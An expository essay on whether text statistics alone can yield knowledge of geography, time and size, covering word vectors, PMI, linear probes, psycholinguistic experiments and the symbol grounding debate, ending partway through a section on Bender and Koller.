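# How much structured knowledge of the physical world text statistics alone can supply

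## How word counts become word vectors, and how facts are read from them

Text contains information about the physical world that no single sentence states. Reporters mention Memphis and Nashville, both in Tennessee, in the same paragraph more often than Memphis and Seattle, and historians write "1914" near "1915" more often than near "1815". A program that only counts words can therefore recover something about where cities are and the order of years. Linguists described the underlying idea in the 1950s, when they did the analysis by hand. It is now relevant to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are trained mostly on text. Researchers still disagree about how much knowledge of place, time and size text can supply by itself. Some think it can supply a great deal, given enough text, because the way people use language reflects how the world is arranged. Others argue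 that words learned only from other words lack grounding, a connection to the things they stand for, and that more text does not fix this.

"Text statistics alone" covers more than one kind of pattern. The simplest is the pair count, which is how often two words co-occur, or appear within the same stretch of text, such as a five-word window or a paragraph. Programs can compress a large table of these counts into static word vectors, which give each word one list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. Language models pick up richer patterns, including word order and long-range context, because they are trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The phrase excludes information from other sources, such as photographs, sensors, and answers that a researcher supplies by hand.

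### The distributional hypothesis

All of these methods rest on the distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings turn up in similar surroundings. *Distributional Semantics*, an encyclopedia entry by Boleda (2026), gives the example of "cat" and "dog", either of which fits the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet". Sahlgren (2021) notes that researchers usually credit the idea to the American linguist Zellig Harris. Harris argued in 1954 that one could work out how "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer" relate in meaning just by comparing the sentences they occur in. "Oculist" shares nearly all its surroundings with "eye-doctor" but only some with "lawyer".

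The methods reverse the hypothesis by inferring meaning from surroundings instead of surroundings from meaning, and this inference can fail. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) quotes Harris's own counterexample, "bumped into a pole", which can describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with someone from Poland.

The field's slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth. In the same passage of *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, Firth (1957) listed the usual companions of the English month names, among them "April showers", "August Bank Holiday" and "March hare". The showers come from the British climate, the holiday from the British calendar, and the hare from an idiom that readers know through *Alice in Wonderland*. A program that counts word pairs doesn't record these different sources. Brunila and LaViolette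 stress that for Firth the analysis of language began with the "context of situation", including the people, objects and events around an utterance, whereas Harris wanted a linguistics of form alone. Anyone who builds vectors only from text is therefore following Harris rather than Firth.

### Correcting counts for chance

Raw pair counts mislead, because common words turn up next to everything. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), a quantity from information theory for which the standard reference on word pairs is Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. In raw counts, the form that *InfiniteWalk* (2020) also gives, it comes to:

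PMI = log₂ [ (windows with both words × all windows) ÷ (windows with word A × windows with word B) ]

Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000,000 windows (all the numbers here are invented). "Memphis" occurs in 1,000 of them, "Nashville" in 2,000, "Seattle" in 3,000 and "the" in 900,000. "Memphis" therefore occurs in one window in a thousand. If it occurred independently of "Nashville", it would appear in about 2 of the 2,000 windows that contain "Nashville".

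| Pair | Windows with both | Windows chance predicts | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, Nashville | 40 | 2 | 20 | 4.3 |
| Memphis, Seattle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Memphis, the | 900 | 900 | 1 | 0 |

"Memphis" shares far more windows with "the" than with "Nashville", but PMI correctly discounts this because "the" is common everywhere. The logarithm has base 2, so each additional point means the pair appears together twice as often relative to chance, and a pair that appears together half as often as chance predicts scores −1.

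PMI is unreliable at small counts. Two words that each occur only once in the whole collection, in the same window, score about 20, far above Memphis and Nashville, because of a single chance co-occurrence. Many other pairs never share a window, so their ratio is zero, which has no logarithm. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, point out that Memphis and Nashville may never share a paragraph in a given collection, although they would in a larger one. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore used the other words around each name, as word vectors do.

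### Compressing the counts

The PMI values of "Memphis" with every word in the vocabulary form a vector for "Memphis", but it is very long, and many of its entries are noisy or missing. The three best-known methods replace it with a few hundred numbers. With so few numbers, words with similar PMI values must get similar vectors, so "Memphis" and "Nashville" come out similar if both often appear near "Tennessee", even if they never appear near each other.

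Latent semantic analysis, which dates from around 1990, starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph. Louwerse and Zwaan's table for the *New York Times* covered 53,263 words and 35,299 paragraphs. They took logarithms of the counts, so that a tenth mention adds less than a second, and applied a standard weighting for how informative each word is. Singular value decomposition then rewrites the table as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. A strong pattern might consist of words common in baseball reports, whose counts rise and fall together from paragraph to paragraph. Louwerse and Zwaan kept the 300 strongest patterns, and a word's vector lists how much of each one it contains.

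Word2vec, from 2013, learns word vectors directly from text, without building a table of co-occurrence counts. In its skip-gram version, as *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) describes it, the program predicts a nearby word from the middle word of a window. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour. The score for a pair is the dot product of the middle word's middle vector and the neighbour's neighbour vector, found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. Training raises the score of pairs that occurred in the text and lowers the score of a few "noise" pairs in which the neighbour is a random word.

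Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that this training is mostly equivalent to counting. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) explains that, with k noise pairs for every real one, the target score is PMI minus the logarithm of k. With five noise pairs, the target is the logarithm of 20 ÷ 5 for Memphis and Nashville, which is positive, and the logarithm of 1 ÷ 5 for Memphis and Seattle, which is negative. *InfiniteWalk* notes that the original proof assumes vectors at least as long as the vocabulary. Vectors used in practice have about 300 numbers, so they can only approximate the targets, and in effect they keep the strongest patterns in the PMI table.

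GloVe (2014) starts from counts. It adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words, plus one extra number for each word, is close to the logarithm of their pair count. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) therefore links GloVe to the table of log counts and word2vec to the PMI table. The two methods differ less than this suggests, because GloVe's extra numbers can account for how common each word is, and subtracting the logarithms of both words' frequencies from the log count gives PMI, up to a constant.

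The usual measure of similarity between two word vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, Memphis might have the vector (4, 3, 0), Nashville (3, 4, 0) and Seattle (0, 3, 4). Each has length 5. The dot product of Memphis and Nashville is 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by the product of their lengths, 5 × 5, gives a cosine of 0.96. For Memphis and Seattle it is 9 ÷ 25, or 0.36. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (40, 30, 0) has a cosine of 1 with (4, 3, 0).

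PMI is high when two words appear together, while the cosine between their vectors is high when they appear among the same other words. A writer who uses "oculist" has little reason to use "eye-doctor" in the same sentence, so the pair may have an unremarkable PMI but a cosine near 1.

### From static vectors to language models

A static vector combines all uses of a word. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) gives the example of "sharp", which has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Similarly, the vector for "Memphis" mixes the city in Tennessee with the ancient capital of Egypt. A language model instead computes activations, which are internal numbers that change with context as it processes a text. Boleda describes language models as a generalisation of distributional semantics, with a table much like a set of static word vectors at the bottom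 and many layers of processing above it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, reports that networks learn simple statistics, such as the frequencies of short word sequences, before complex ones. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) take findings of this kind as a sign that language models build their context-dependent processing on top of coarse pair statistics. That suggestion concerns how training proceeds and doesn't settle what a finished model contains. Barenholtz uses static vectors more safely, as a lower bound, since anything one can read from them was available without processing context.

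### Three ways of reading a fact out

A place's latitude can't be seen by looking at the 300 numbers in its word vector. Researchers have three main ways of extracting it, which differ in how much outside information they use.

Of the methods for reading facts from word vectors, multidimensional scaling (MDS) adds the least outside information. It takes a table of dissimilarities between items and places the items on a plane so that the distances between them match the table. From distances of 3, 4 and 5 between three towns, it would draw a right-angled triangle. With many items, no layout matches the table perfectly, so the program starts from a rough layout and shifts the points until the mismatch hardly falls any more. Louwerse and Zwaan computed the cosine for every pair among 50 American cities, turned the cosines into distances and ran MDS on them, without entering any city's coordinates.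 They chose which words to include and how many dimensions to use, and consulted the real map only to score the result. The drawing doesn't show which way is north, since rotating or flipping it leaves its distances unchanged, and it has no scale in kilometres.

A second method suits properties like size that have a pair of opposite words. Researchers draw a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "large", project each animal's vector onto it, and rank the animals by where they land. The only outside help is the choice of the two words. Cosine similarity alone would work poorly here because "small" and "large" occur in much the same sentences and so have similar vectors, whereas the line isolates the difference between them.

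Then there is the linear probe, which is the workhorse of recent research and the method that needs the most care. A probe is a weighted sum:

predicted latitude = constant + (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + …

If a city had the vector (4, 2), a probe with a constant of 30 and weights of 2 and −1 would predict a latitude of 30 + 8 − 2 = 36 degrees north, about right for Nashville. To find the weights, a researcher gives a fitting program city vectors with their true latitudes, and the program finds the weights that make the errors small. The same method works on a language model's activations.

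A probe therefore adds outside information, because the labels used to fit it come from an atlas. With 300 weights and only 50 cities, a probe can in general fit any latitudes perfectly, even random ones. For this reason researchers score probes on cities they kept out of the fitting, and many, including Barenholtz, also penalize large weights. The labels don't give the probe the positions of these held-out cities. If it places them well, their vectors must contain something that varies with latitude, though perhaps only an association with a country's name or with words about snow. A harder test, the group holdout, keeps a whole country, continent or period out of the fitting, so that the probe can't rely on neighbouring examples.

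### Scoring the result

Two scores recur in this literature, and one can look excellent while the other is terrible. Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall in step with the truth, from −1 through 0 to 1. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. To compute it, add up the squared errors, divide by the squared errors one would make by always guessing the mean, and subtract the result from 1. Here are four imaginary towns and two probes:

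| | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True latitude | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 |
| Probe A | 32 | 33 | 39 | 40 |
| Probe B | 42 | 43 | 49 | 50 |

The mean latitude is 36, and guessing 36 every time gives squared errors of 36 + 4 + 4 + 36 = 80. Probe A's squared errors are 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, so its R² is 1 − 10/80, or 0.88. Its correlation with the true latitudes is 0.95. Probe B makes the same predictions shifted ten degrees north. Its correlation is still 0.95, because the shift preserves the predictions' order and spacing, but its squared errors add up to 410 and its R² is −4.1. A negative R² means the probe's predictions were less accurate than guessing the mean every time.

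MDS results are usually reported as correlations because an MDS drawing isn't in degrees. Squaring a correlation gives the R² of the best straight line between the two quantities, which makes MDS results easier to compare with those from probes. In Louwerse and Zwaan's drawing from *Wall Street Journal* text, one axis correlated with true longitude at 0.61, so such a line would account for about 37 per cent of the variation. A probe's predictions are scored only on how close they are to the true number of degrees. Barenholtz fitted probes to static vectors for tens of thousands of places worldwide and found an R² between 0.50 and 0.59 on places not used in the fitting.

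### What a good probe score leaves open

A probe's score needs a baseline for comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, recounts several studies in which probes read a significant amount of information even from networks with random weights. One check is to scramble the labels and fit the probe again. The gap between the real score and the scrambled one, called selectivity, shows how much of the success was memorising. Linear probes tend to do well on this check and more flexible ones badly, which is the main argument for keeping probes simple. A probe may also get 4,096 numbers from a language model but only 300 from a static vector. More numbers alone raise R², so Barenholtz also compared the two after cutting both to 300.

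Even a probe that passes these checks does not show that a model uses the information the probe reads out, because the probe is fitted separately from the model's own task of predicting words. Belinkov describes experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed information that a probe relied on, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and then checked whether the model got worse at predicting words. A high probe score did not reliably go with a large drop. Giulianelli and colleagues got the opposite result for whether a verb should be singular or plural. When they used a probe to adjust the activations, the model did better on sentences that test this property. So models use some of the information that probes find but may not use the rest, and only interventions like these can begin to distinguish the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that even when removing information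 has no effect, this is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. A low probe score is also weak evidence that a property is absent, since the activations may contain it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

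## The case that language use records how the world is arranged

A method can recover latitude from word vectors only if what people write reflects latitude in some way. The researchers who argued most directly that it does were psychologists, who began by asking how children learn so much from reading.

### How weak constraints add up

*A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) starts from a puzzle about vocabulary. A typical American seventh grader, aged about twelve, learns the meanings of 10 to 15 words a day. Most of them must come from reading, since hardly anyone teaches her words and she already knows nearly all the words she hears. But studies that tested the vocabulary of children reading school texts found that they learn only about one word per 20 paragraphs. She reads fewer than 50 paragraphs a day, which should teach her fewer than three words. Apparently she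 also gets better at words she did not meet that day.

Plato explained such puzzles by proposing that people are born with most of their knowledge. Landauer and Dumais proposed instead that some domains of knowledge contain vast numbers of weak interrelations, and that a learner can infer far more from them together than from any one alone. They compared this to bolting three beams into a triangle. With two bolts the beams still swing freely, but a third fixes all three angles at once, although no single bolt fixes any angle by itself.

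Distances between cities work in much the same way. A flat map of 50 cities has 100 coordinates, but 50 cities form 1,225 pairs. Even if each pair's co-occurrence is a poor guide to the distance between the two cities, all the pairs together tightly limit where the cities can be. This works only if the errors differ from pair to pair. If newspapers mention financial centres together regardless of distance, adding more pairs of financial centres won't help.

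Landauer and Dumais tested their idea on vocabulary with latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of words and paragraphs into a few hundred patterns. The program began with no knowledge of language or the physical world. Because all the words share the same patterns, a new paragraph can change the vectors of words that don't occur in it. For example, a paragraph about a sloop in a harbour could shift the vector for "yacht". On a standard multiple-choice synonym test, the program improved about as much per paragraph as schoolchildren do, and most of its gains came from these indirect effects rather than from words appearing together.

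Landauer and Dumais's conservative interpretation was that word use contains a substantial part of the information needed to answer vocabulary questions, which is enough for the question of what text contains. They also offered a radical interpretation, that human learning in general works by a similar mechanism. This one needs evidence from people as well because, as they conceded, a program can match people on the same data without working the way people do.

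They also warned that weak constraints may show their effect only in natural collections of text about as large as what a person reads, so an experiment with a miniature language could miss it entirely. Supporters of the view can use this warning to excuse failures on small collections, but it also commits them to predicting that results will improve as the amount of text grows.

A synonym test, though, only measures knowledge of which words have similar meanings. A program could pass it without any information about whether attics are above basements. To infer the layout of the world from word similarity, one needs a reason why that layout would affect the wording.

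### Louwerse's symbol interdependency hypothesis

Max Louwerse, the cognitive scientist who made city maps from newspaper text with Zwaan, gave such a reason. People perceive the world before they describe it, and how they perceive it affects which words they put together and in what order. English speakers say "up and down", "top and bottom" and "knees and toes", with the higher thing first. A program that counts how often one word comes before another can pick up relative height from these phrases, even though nobody writes them to convey it.

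*Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics* (Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse, 2013) summarises Louwerse's symbol interdependency hypothesis as the claim that language encodes perceptual information and that people use both word statistics and perceptual simulation when they think about concepts. Perceptual simulation means partly reactivating the sensory and motor states of earlier experience, such as the sight of an attic. Which process dominates depends on the task and on what people are looking at. On this account, a word's neighbours in language give a reader a quick, rough meaning, and the reader can simulate the thing when the task calls for more precision.

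Louwerse claims that people don't have to ground every word every time they use it, because other people's perception has already affected how the words go together. *A test of the symbol interdependency hypothesis* (Malhi and Buchanan, 2018) quotes a passage in which he stresses the structure of language "without discarding the notion of symbol grounding".

Recchia and Louwerse illustrate this in *Grounding the Ungrounded* with a reader who knows San Francisco, Berkeley and Oakland and comes across a new name, Hayward, in a passage about all three. If understanding always requires simulation, she has to picture something like a map of the area even to form the weak idea that Hayward is probably a city near San Francisco. On Louwerse's theory, she can just associate the new name with the other three and keep reading. If someone later asks her where Hayward is, she can work out a rough location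 from the places she already knows.

### The attic and the basement

The best-known test of these ideas was first presented as evidence for simulation. In 2003 Rolf Zwaan and Richard Yaxley, psychologists at Florida State University, showed students pairs of words and asked them to decide quickly whether the two were related in meaning. Some pairs named things with a usual vertical order, such as "attic" and "basement" or "branch" and "root". Half of these pairs were stacked in an iconic arrangement, which matches the world (attic on top), and half in reverse. Other students saw the pairs side by side, with the word for the upper thing on the left or right. In a third experiment, each student saw both layouts.

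| Experiment | Students | Layout | Upper thing first | Lower thing first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | One above the other | 1,117 ms | 1,169 ms | 52 ms |
| 2 | 40 | Side by side | 1,169 ms | 1,181 ms | 12 ms, not significant |
| 3 | 48 | One above the other | 1,131 ms | 1,184 ms | 53 ms |
| 3 | 48 | Side by side | 1,215 ms | 1,207 ms | −8 ms, not significant |

Students answered about a twentieth of a second faster when "attic" appeared above "basement" than when the order was reversed, even though the question had nothing to do with position. Zwaan and Yaxley proposed that each word makes the reader simulate the thing in its usual place, so a reversed pair conflicts with the simulation. They acknowledged that the data also fit a simpler explanation, in which memory stores a label such as "top" with "attic". They preferred simulation because a follow-up study found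 the effect only when the words went first to the right half of the brain, where they expected perceptual simulation to take place.

They had also tried to leave out pairs with a fixed order in English, and removed "bread" and "butter" when they noticed that the pair had slipped in. They used latent semantic analysis to confirm that their pairs were related, but that method ignores word order, so they couldn't have used it to check whether writers usually put "attic" first.

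In *Embodied relations are encoded in language* (2008), Louwerse found that iconic pairs, which name the higher object first, are more frequent in text than the same pairs reversed. According to Tillman and colleagues, word-order frequency also explained response times better than a perceptual measure did. Students may therefore have responded quickly to "attic" displayed above "basement" partly because they read from the top down and met the words in a familiar order.

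Word order can't fully explain the advantage, at least not in a form that ignores where the words appear on the screen. The advantage disappeared when the words were shown side by side, even though someone reading from left to right still meets "attic" before "basement". Louwerse himself presented word order as a complement to simulation.

If word order and spatial arrangement both matter, it should be possible to strengthen the effect of one and weaken the other. Louwerse and Patrick Jeuniaux tested this in four experiments in *The linguistic and embodied nature of conceptual processing* (2010). Participants saw pairs of words or pictures and judged either whether the two items were related or whether they stood in their real-world arrangement. Word-order frequency predicted speed and errors better for words, and spatial arrangement predicted them better for pictures. Word order had the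 strongest effect when people judged whether words were related, and spatial arrangement had the strongest effect when they judged the arrangement of pictures. Both factors had some effect in both tasks.

Louwerse and Hutchinson (2012), in *Neurological Evidence Linguistic Processes Precede Perceptual Simulation in Conceptual Processing*, repeated the half of this design that used words. They gave 64 word pairs to 33 students, of whom 15 judged relatedness and 18 judged arrangement. For the linguistic factor they took the logarithm of how often each order occurs in a very large collection of short word sequences from the web. For the perceptual factor, 24 other people rated from 1 to 6 how likely the first thing was to be above the second in the real world. A regression then estimated how much each factor changed response times with the other held constant:

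| Question to the students | One unit more log frequency | One point more on the position rating |
|---|---|---|
| Are the words related? | −62 ms (t = −5.0) | +14 ms (t = 0.7) |
| Do the words stand as the things do? | −28 ms (t = −2.2) | −49 ms (t = −2.4) |

The milliseconds in the two columns aren't comparable, because one is per unit of log frequency and the other is per point on a rating scale. The t values are a better guide. A t value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and one beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. For relatedness, word order clearly matters and rated position doesn't. For arrangement, Louwerse and Hutchinson conclude that position explains response times better, but the t values, −2.4 and −2.2, are nearly equal.

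The two factors are also hard to separate. On Louwerse's theory, writers put "attic" first because attics are on top, so the two measures overlap. A regression credits each measure only with what it predicts beyond the other, and a precise count may predict better than a rough six-point rating even where much of the effect comes from perception. Bernabeu, in *General discussion of Study 2*, reanalysed three existing data sets and found that language-based information had larger effects than vision-based information. The same caution applies there, because a measure taken from text may contain visual information that writers put into it.

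Malhi and Buchanan, at another university, replaced word order with semantic neighbourhood distance, which is based on how close a word is to its neighbours in a co-occurrence model. They also included abstract pairs as well as concrete ones. Consistent with the hypothesis, the text measure mattered when people judged relatedness, and the spatial arrangement mattered when they judged position. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on set phrases like "top and bottom".

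Tillman and colleagues extended the experiment to geography by asking 93 students whether pairs of large American cities were close together. The names were arranged either as on a map (the more northern city above, or the more western one on the left) or in reverse. When the layout matched the map, the real difference in latitude or longitude predicted response times, but how often the two names occur in that order did not. When the layout was reversed, both predicted response times, although the effect of frequency was modest, especially for names side by side (p = 0.013 for vertical pairs and 0.044 for horizontal ones). The researchers had expected people to fall back on word statistics when the layout made simulation harder.

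The result counts for more because they made that prediction in advance. A theory in which the balance between words and perception shifts with the task and the stimulus can explain almost any mixture of effects after the fact. Theories on the other side have a similar problem. In *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), who themselves think people represent concepts by simulation, complain that the leading simulation theories are hard to falsify.

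### Barsalou's rival reading

Lawrence Barsalou, a psychologist and the best-known advocate of simulation, accepts much of this evidence but interprets it differently. In 2008 he and his colleagues proposed the language and situated simulation theory in *Language and simulation in conceptual processing*. Simmons, Hamann and colleagues describe the proposed sequence in *fMRI evidence for word association and situated simulation in conceptual processing*. A word first activates other words, such as its common associates. The brain's systems for perception, action and mental states respond more slowly by simulating a situation, and it is this simulation that represents the word's meaning.

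Both camps report evidence that people draw on language early and on perceptual simulation later. In *Property generation reflects word association and situated simulation* (2011), a study from Barsalou's side, people listed properties of things, and a companion brain-imaging experiment traced the early answers to language areas and the later ones to simulation areas. On Louwerse's side, Louwerse and Connell (2011) found that word statistics better predicted quick responses and perceptual measures better predicted slow ones. Louwerse and Hutchinson also recorded brain activity during their experiment. The strongest source of activity was near a language region about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds after the words appeared, and near a visual region shortly before the response. However, they used a cheap headset with 14 electrodes and describe the locations as approximate.

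According to Recchia and Louwerse, Louwerse and Barsalou agree that words become active before simulations, that the two influence each other, and that people can do some tasks with word associations alone. Louwerse considers those associations part of what a word means to a reader, whereas Barsalou holds that only the simulation carries meaning and that word associations let people get through some laboratory tasks without it. On Barsalou's account, a student who correctly answers that "attic" and "basement" are related may have done so without accessing the meaning of either word.

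More response-time data won't settle this, because both theories predict fast effects of words and slower effects of perception. Recchia and Louwerse suggest that those who hold that only simulation carries meaning need to show that it occurs every time someone accesses a meaning. Louwerse, in turn, needs to show that information such as a city's location can be inferred by combining word statistics with already known locations, and that people actually infer it this way. The first claim can be tested without human subjects, using only text and a map. Barsalou's position resembles earlier philosophical objections by John Searle and Stevan Harnad to systems that only manipulate symbols.

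The disagreement matters less for the narrower question of what text contains. Barsalou can accept that text carries some information about how the world is arranged while denying that someone who learns only that information understands the words. Researchers sympathetic to embodiment have started to study this information themselves. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, includes models built from word statistics among its methods, as a way to find out how texts encode grounded knowledge. Friedrich and colleagues report that most researchers now hold a "hybrid" view, in which people use both perceptual and non-perceptual representations.

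### Predictions for place, time and size

The view's firmest prediction is that a program should be able to recover a rough map from the contexts in which city names occur. Recchia and Louwerse compare this to Waldo Tobler's first law of geography, that near things are more related than distant things. The Hayward example also suggests that location estimates should improve when the program is also given the true positions of some cities, because it can then place an unfamiliar name among known ones.

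Something similar should hold for time. Events a year apart tend to involve the same people, wars and governments, so the names of neighbouring years should appear near similar words. Writers also tend to tell events in the order they happened, as in Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered", so word order might reveal which end of a sequence came first. Word vectors that ignore order lack that clue, so any information they contain about direction would have to come from elsewhere.

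Size is harder to recover from text than location. Two nearby cities share roads, weather and football fixtures, which give people reasons to mention them together, but a whale and an oak tree share very little besides being large. Information about size would have to come from adjectives and comparisons, such as "a tiny shrew" or "as big as a house". If Louwerse is right that perception affects wording, these should be enough to rank many animals and objects roughly by size. But writers seldom mention that an elephant is large, because readers already know it, and the theory doesn't specify how much information survives such omissions. Colour raises the same problem, and one way to study it is with people blind from birth, who learn about colour mainly from what others say.

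## The case that word forms alone cannot supply meaning

Suppose a program's only information about lemons is everything ever written about them. People who deny that it knows what "lemon" means may be making any of three claims. The reference claim is that nothing connects the word to actual lemons, because the program can only relate it to other words. The experience claim is that part of what people know about lemons, such as how sourness tastes, isn't in words. The missing-facts claim is that writers leave out what everyone can see, such as that a lemon fits in one hand, so the text lacks even some facts that words could describe.

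Each claim could be true without the others. Labelled photographs would connect the word "lemon" to lemons without conveying their taste. A very thorough encyclopedia could fill in the missing facts and still contain only words.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering written questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. He follows rules that match symbols by shape, and his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle argued that he wouldn't understand Chinese by doing this, so a computer that follows the same rules wouldn't either.

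Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, framed the problem as one of learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each unknown word is defined by other unknown words, so the learner never reaches anything that the words stand for. Harnad considers the task difficult for an adult, who can rely on a first language and experience of the world, as codebreakers do, and impossible for someone learning a first language. He adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

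That footnote extends the argument to language models, but Harnad asserts it without much support. Literature contains patterns of use that a dictionary lacks, and those patterns may reflect how the world is arranged. But learning those patterns is not enough to learn what the words refer to. A learner who ran multidimensional scaling on Chinese place names might draw a good map of China without knowing that the symbols named cities.

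Harnad's solution is to connect some words to the senses. If a neural network learns to recognise horses and stripes from sensory input, then "zebra", defined as a horse with stripes, is grounded too, and the system could identify a zebra the first time it saw one. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the general point that the regress stops once enough of the defining words are grounded. Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, puts the minimum for a dictionary at about 1,000 words. Researchers find this minimum by drawing an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines, then looking for the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every circle of definitions. Harnad warns that a child probably needs many more than the minimum. On this account, text can supply most of a vocabulary, provided that the first words are grounded in some other way.

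Searle would not accept that solution because he thought that cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts. Evidence that sensors help a system use words correctly therefore supports Harnad's position but is irrelevant to Searle's.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also points out that Searle's argument covers neural networks, whereas Harnad originally aimed his only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Harnad even listed avoiding the grounding problem as an advantage of neural networks. But the networks he had in mind received sensory input, and by 2025 he was describing ChatGPT, a network trained on text, as completely ungrounded.

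### Experience that words do not convey

Harnad separates what understanding enables people to do from what it feels like to understand. He holds that ChatGPT lacks the feeling, but concedes that nobody can explain why the abilities alone wouldn't be enough.

His example of learning through the senses is a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them toxic. She can learn by trial and error which colours, smells and textures mark the edible ones. Someone who already knows could tell her instead, but only if she knows what the words for those features refer to, which requires acquaintance with the colours and smells themselves. Harnad adds that no description of a real object is complete, and that it needn't be, as long as it separates the edible mushrooms from the toxic ones.

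This leaves plenty for text to supply. A description can't show a reader blind from birth what red looks like, but text may well contain the fact that red is closer to orange than to green. Someone who has never lifted a piano can know that it is heavier than a violin. Word counts can reflect relations such as order and distance, so the experience claim could be true without limiting what a program can learn about latitude, dates or relative size.

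### Facts that nobody writes down

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, note that the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things, and give four-legged dogs as an example. Writers seldom mention that a dog has four legs, but they would if it had three. This gap between how often something is true and how often people write it down is called reporting bias.

Text can contain indirect evidence of facts that writers leave unstated, such as the short distance between Memphis and Nashville. Anyone making the missing-facts claim must therefore show both that writers omit certain facts and that text lacks the indirect evidence from which a program could infer them.

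Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measure a related kind of omission. They split a listener's uncertainty about what a speaker means into two parts:

uncertainty given the words = uncertainty that remains even in context + uncertainty that only context resolves

From this they derive an upper limit on how often any program can recover the speaker's meaning from the utterance alone, however much text it was trained on. They tested the limit on 904,996 short subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so a question about chewing gum may omit the "you". About a fifth of the subtitles had a dropped pronoun. They calculated that a program could name the right pronoun at most about 93 per cent of the time. A simple rule that copied the pronoun when it was present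 and guessed "I" when it was not scored 85 per cent, and probes on six language models did little better.

The limit is narrower than the paper's title suggests. "Context" includes the earlier conversation, which is often text too, so a model that reads the whole scene has information this test withheld. Failing to recover what one speaker meant on one occasion is also different from failing to learn a fact about the world, such as where Memphis is.

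### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller begin their main argument by defining form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define a communicative intent as what a speaker wants to achieve by speaking, such as getting someone to open a window, and this intent concerns something outside language. Meaning is the relation between expressions and the intents they can evoke, and understanding is the process of working out the intent from an expression. They also recognise conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across contexts, which they say must also connect to something outside language so that one can check whether a sentence is true.

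A system that receives only word forms never observes what those forms are paired with. It might still be able to infer this, but the octopus story is meant to show that it can't.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

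O manages small talk well because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to and couldn't build the catapult. It answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when A wrote about similar things. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that O would fail here.

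The bear request is meant to make bluffing impossible. It is new, so O has no earlier reply to copy, and a vague compliment would not help someone who needs a weapon. A good answer has to fit what sticks and bears are like. GPT-2, a leading language model of the time, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar request.

GPT-2's failure is weak evidence for a claim about what is possible in principle, and later models handle such requests far better. They also have more to learn from than O, which has read only two people's conversations, because their training text includes survival guides and accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly form new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a program could, without understanding text as people do, learn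 from it that people sharpen sticks and that bears are strong, and combine such facts in a new situation instead of relying on memorised replies.

The bear example is therefore a better test of missing facts than of reference. A useful reply from O would show that the relevant facts could be recovered from text, but not that O could pick out a stick from a row of objects, which Bender and Koller also say it couldn't do. Another of their thought experiments tests reference more directly. A model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call this test ridiculous, and intend it to be, because nothing in the training connects the word "dog" to the pictures.

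They also cite evidence that children don't pick up a language from television. Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes didn't learn German, and infants learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from a screen. Television has pictures as well as words, though, so these findings suggest that children need interaction and provide little evidence about what a learner could extract from a vast amount of text.

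### What assertions can reveal

One objection to Bender and Koller is that text sometimes includes information about its own meaning, as when programmers write tests stating that two expressions should give the same result. Bender and Koller accept that such tests provide partial grounding for a learner built to recognise them.

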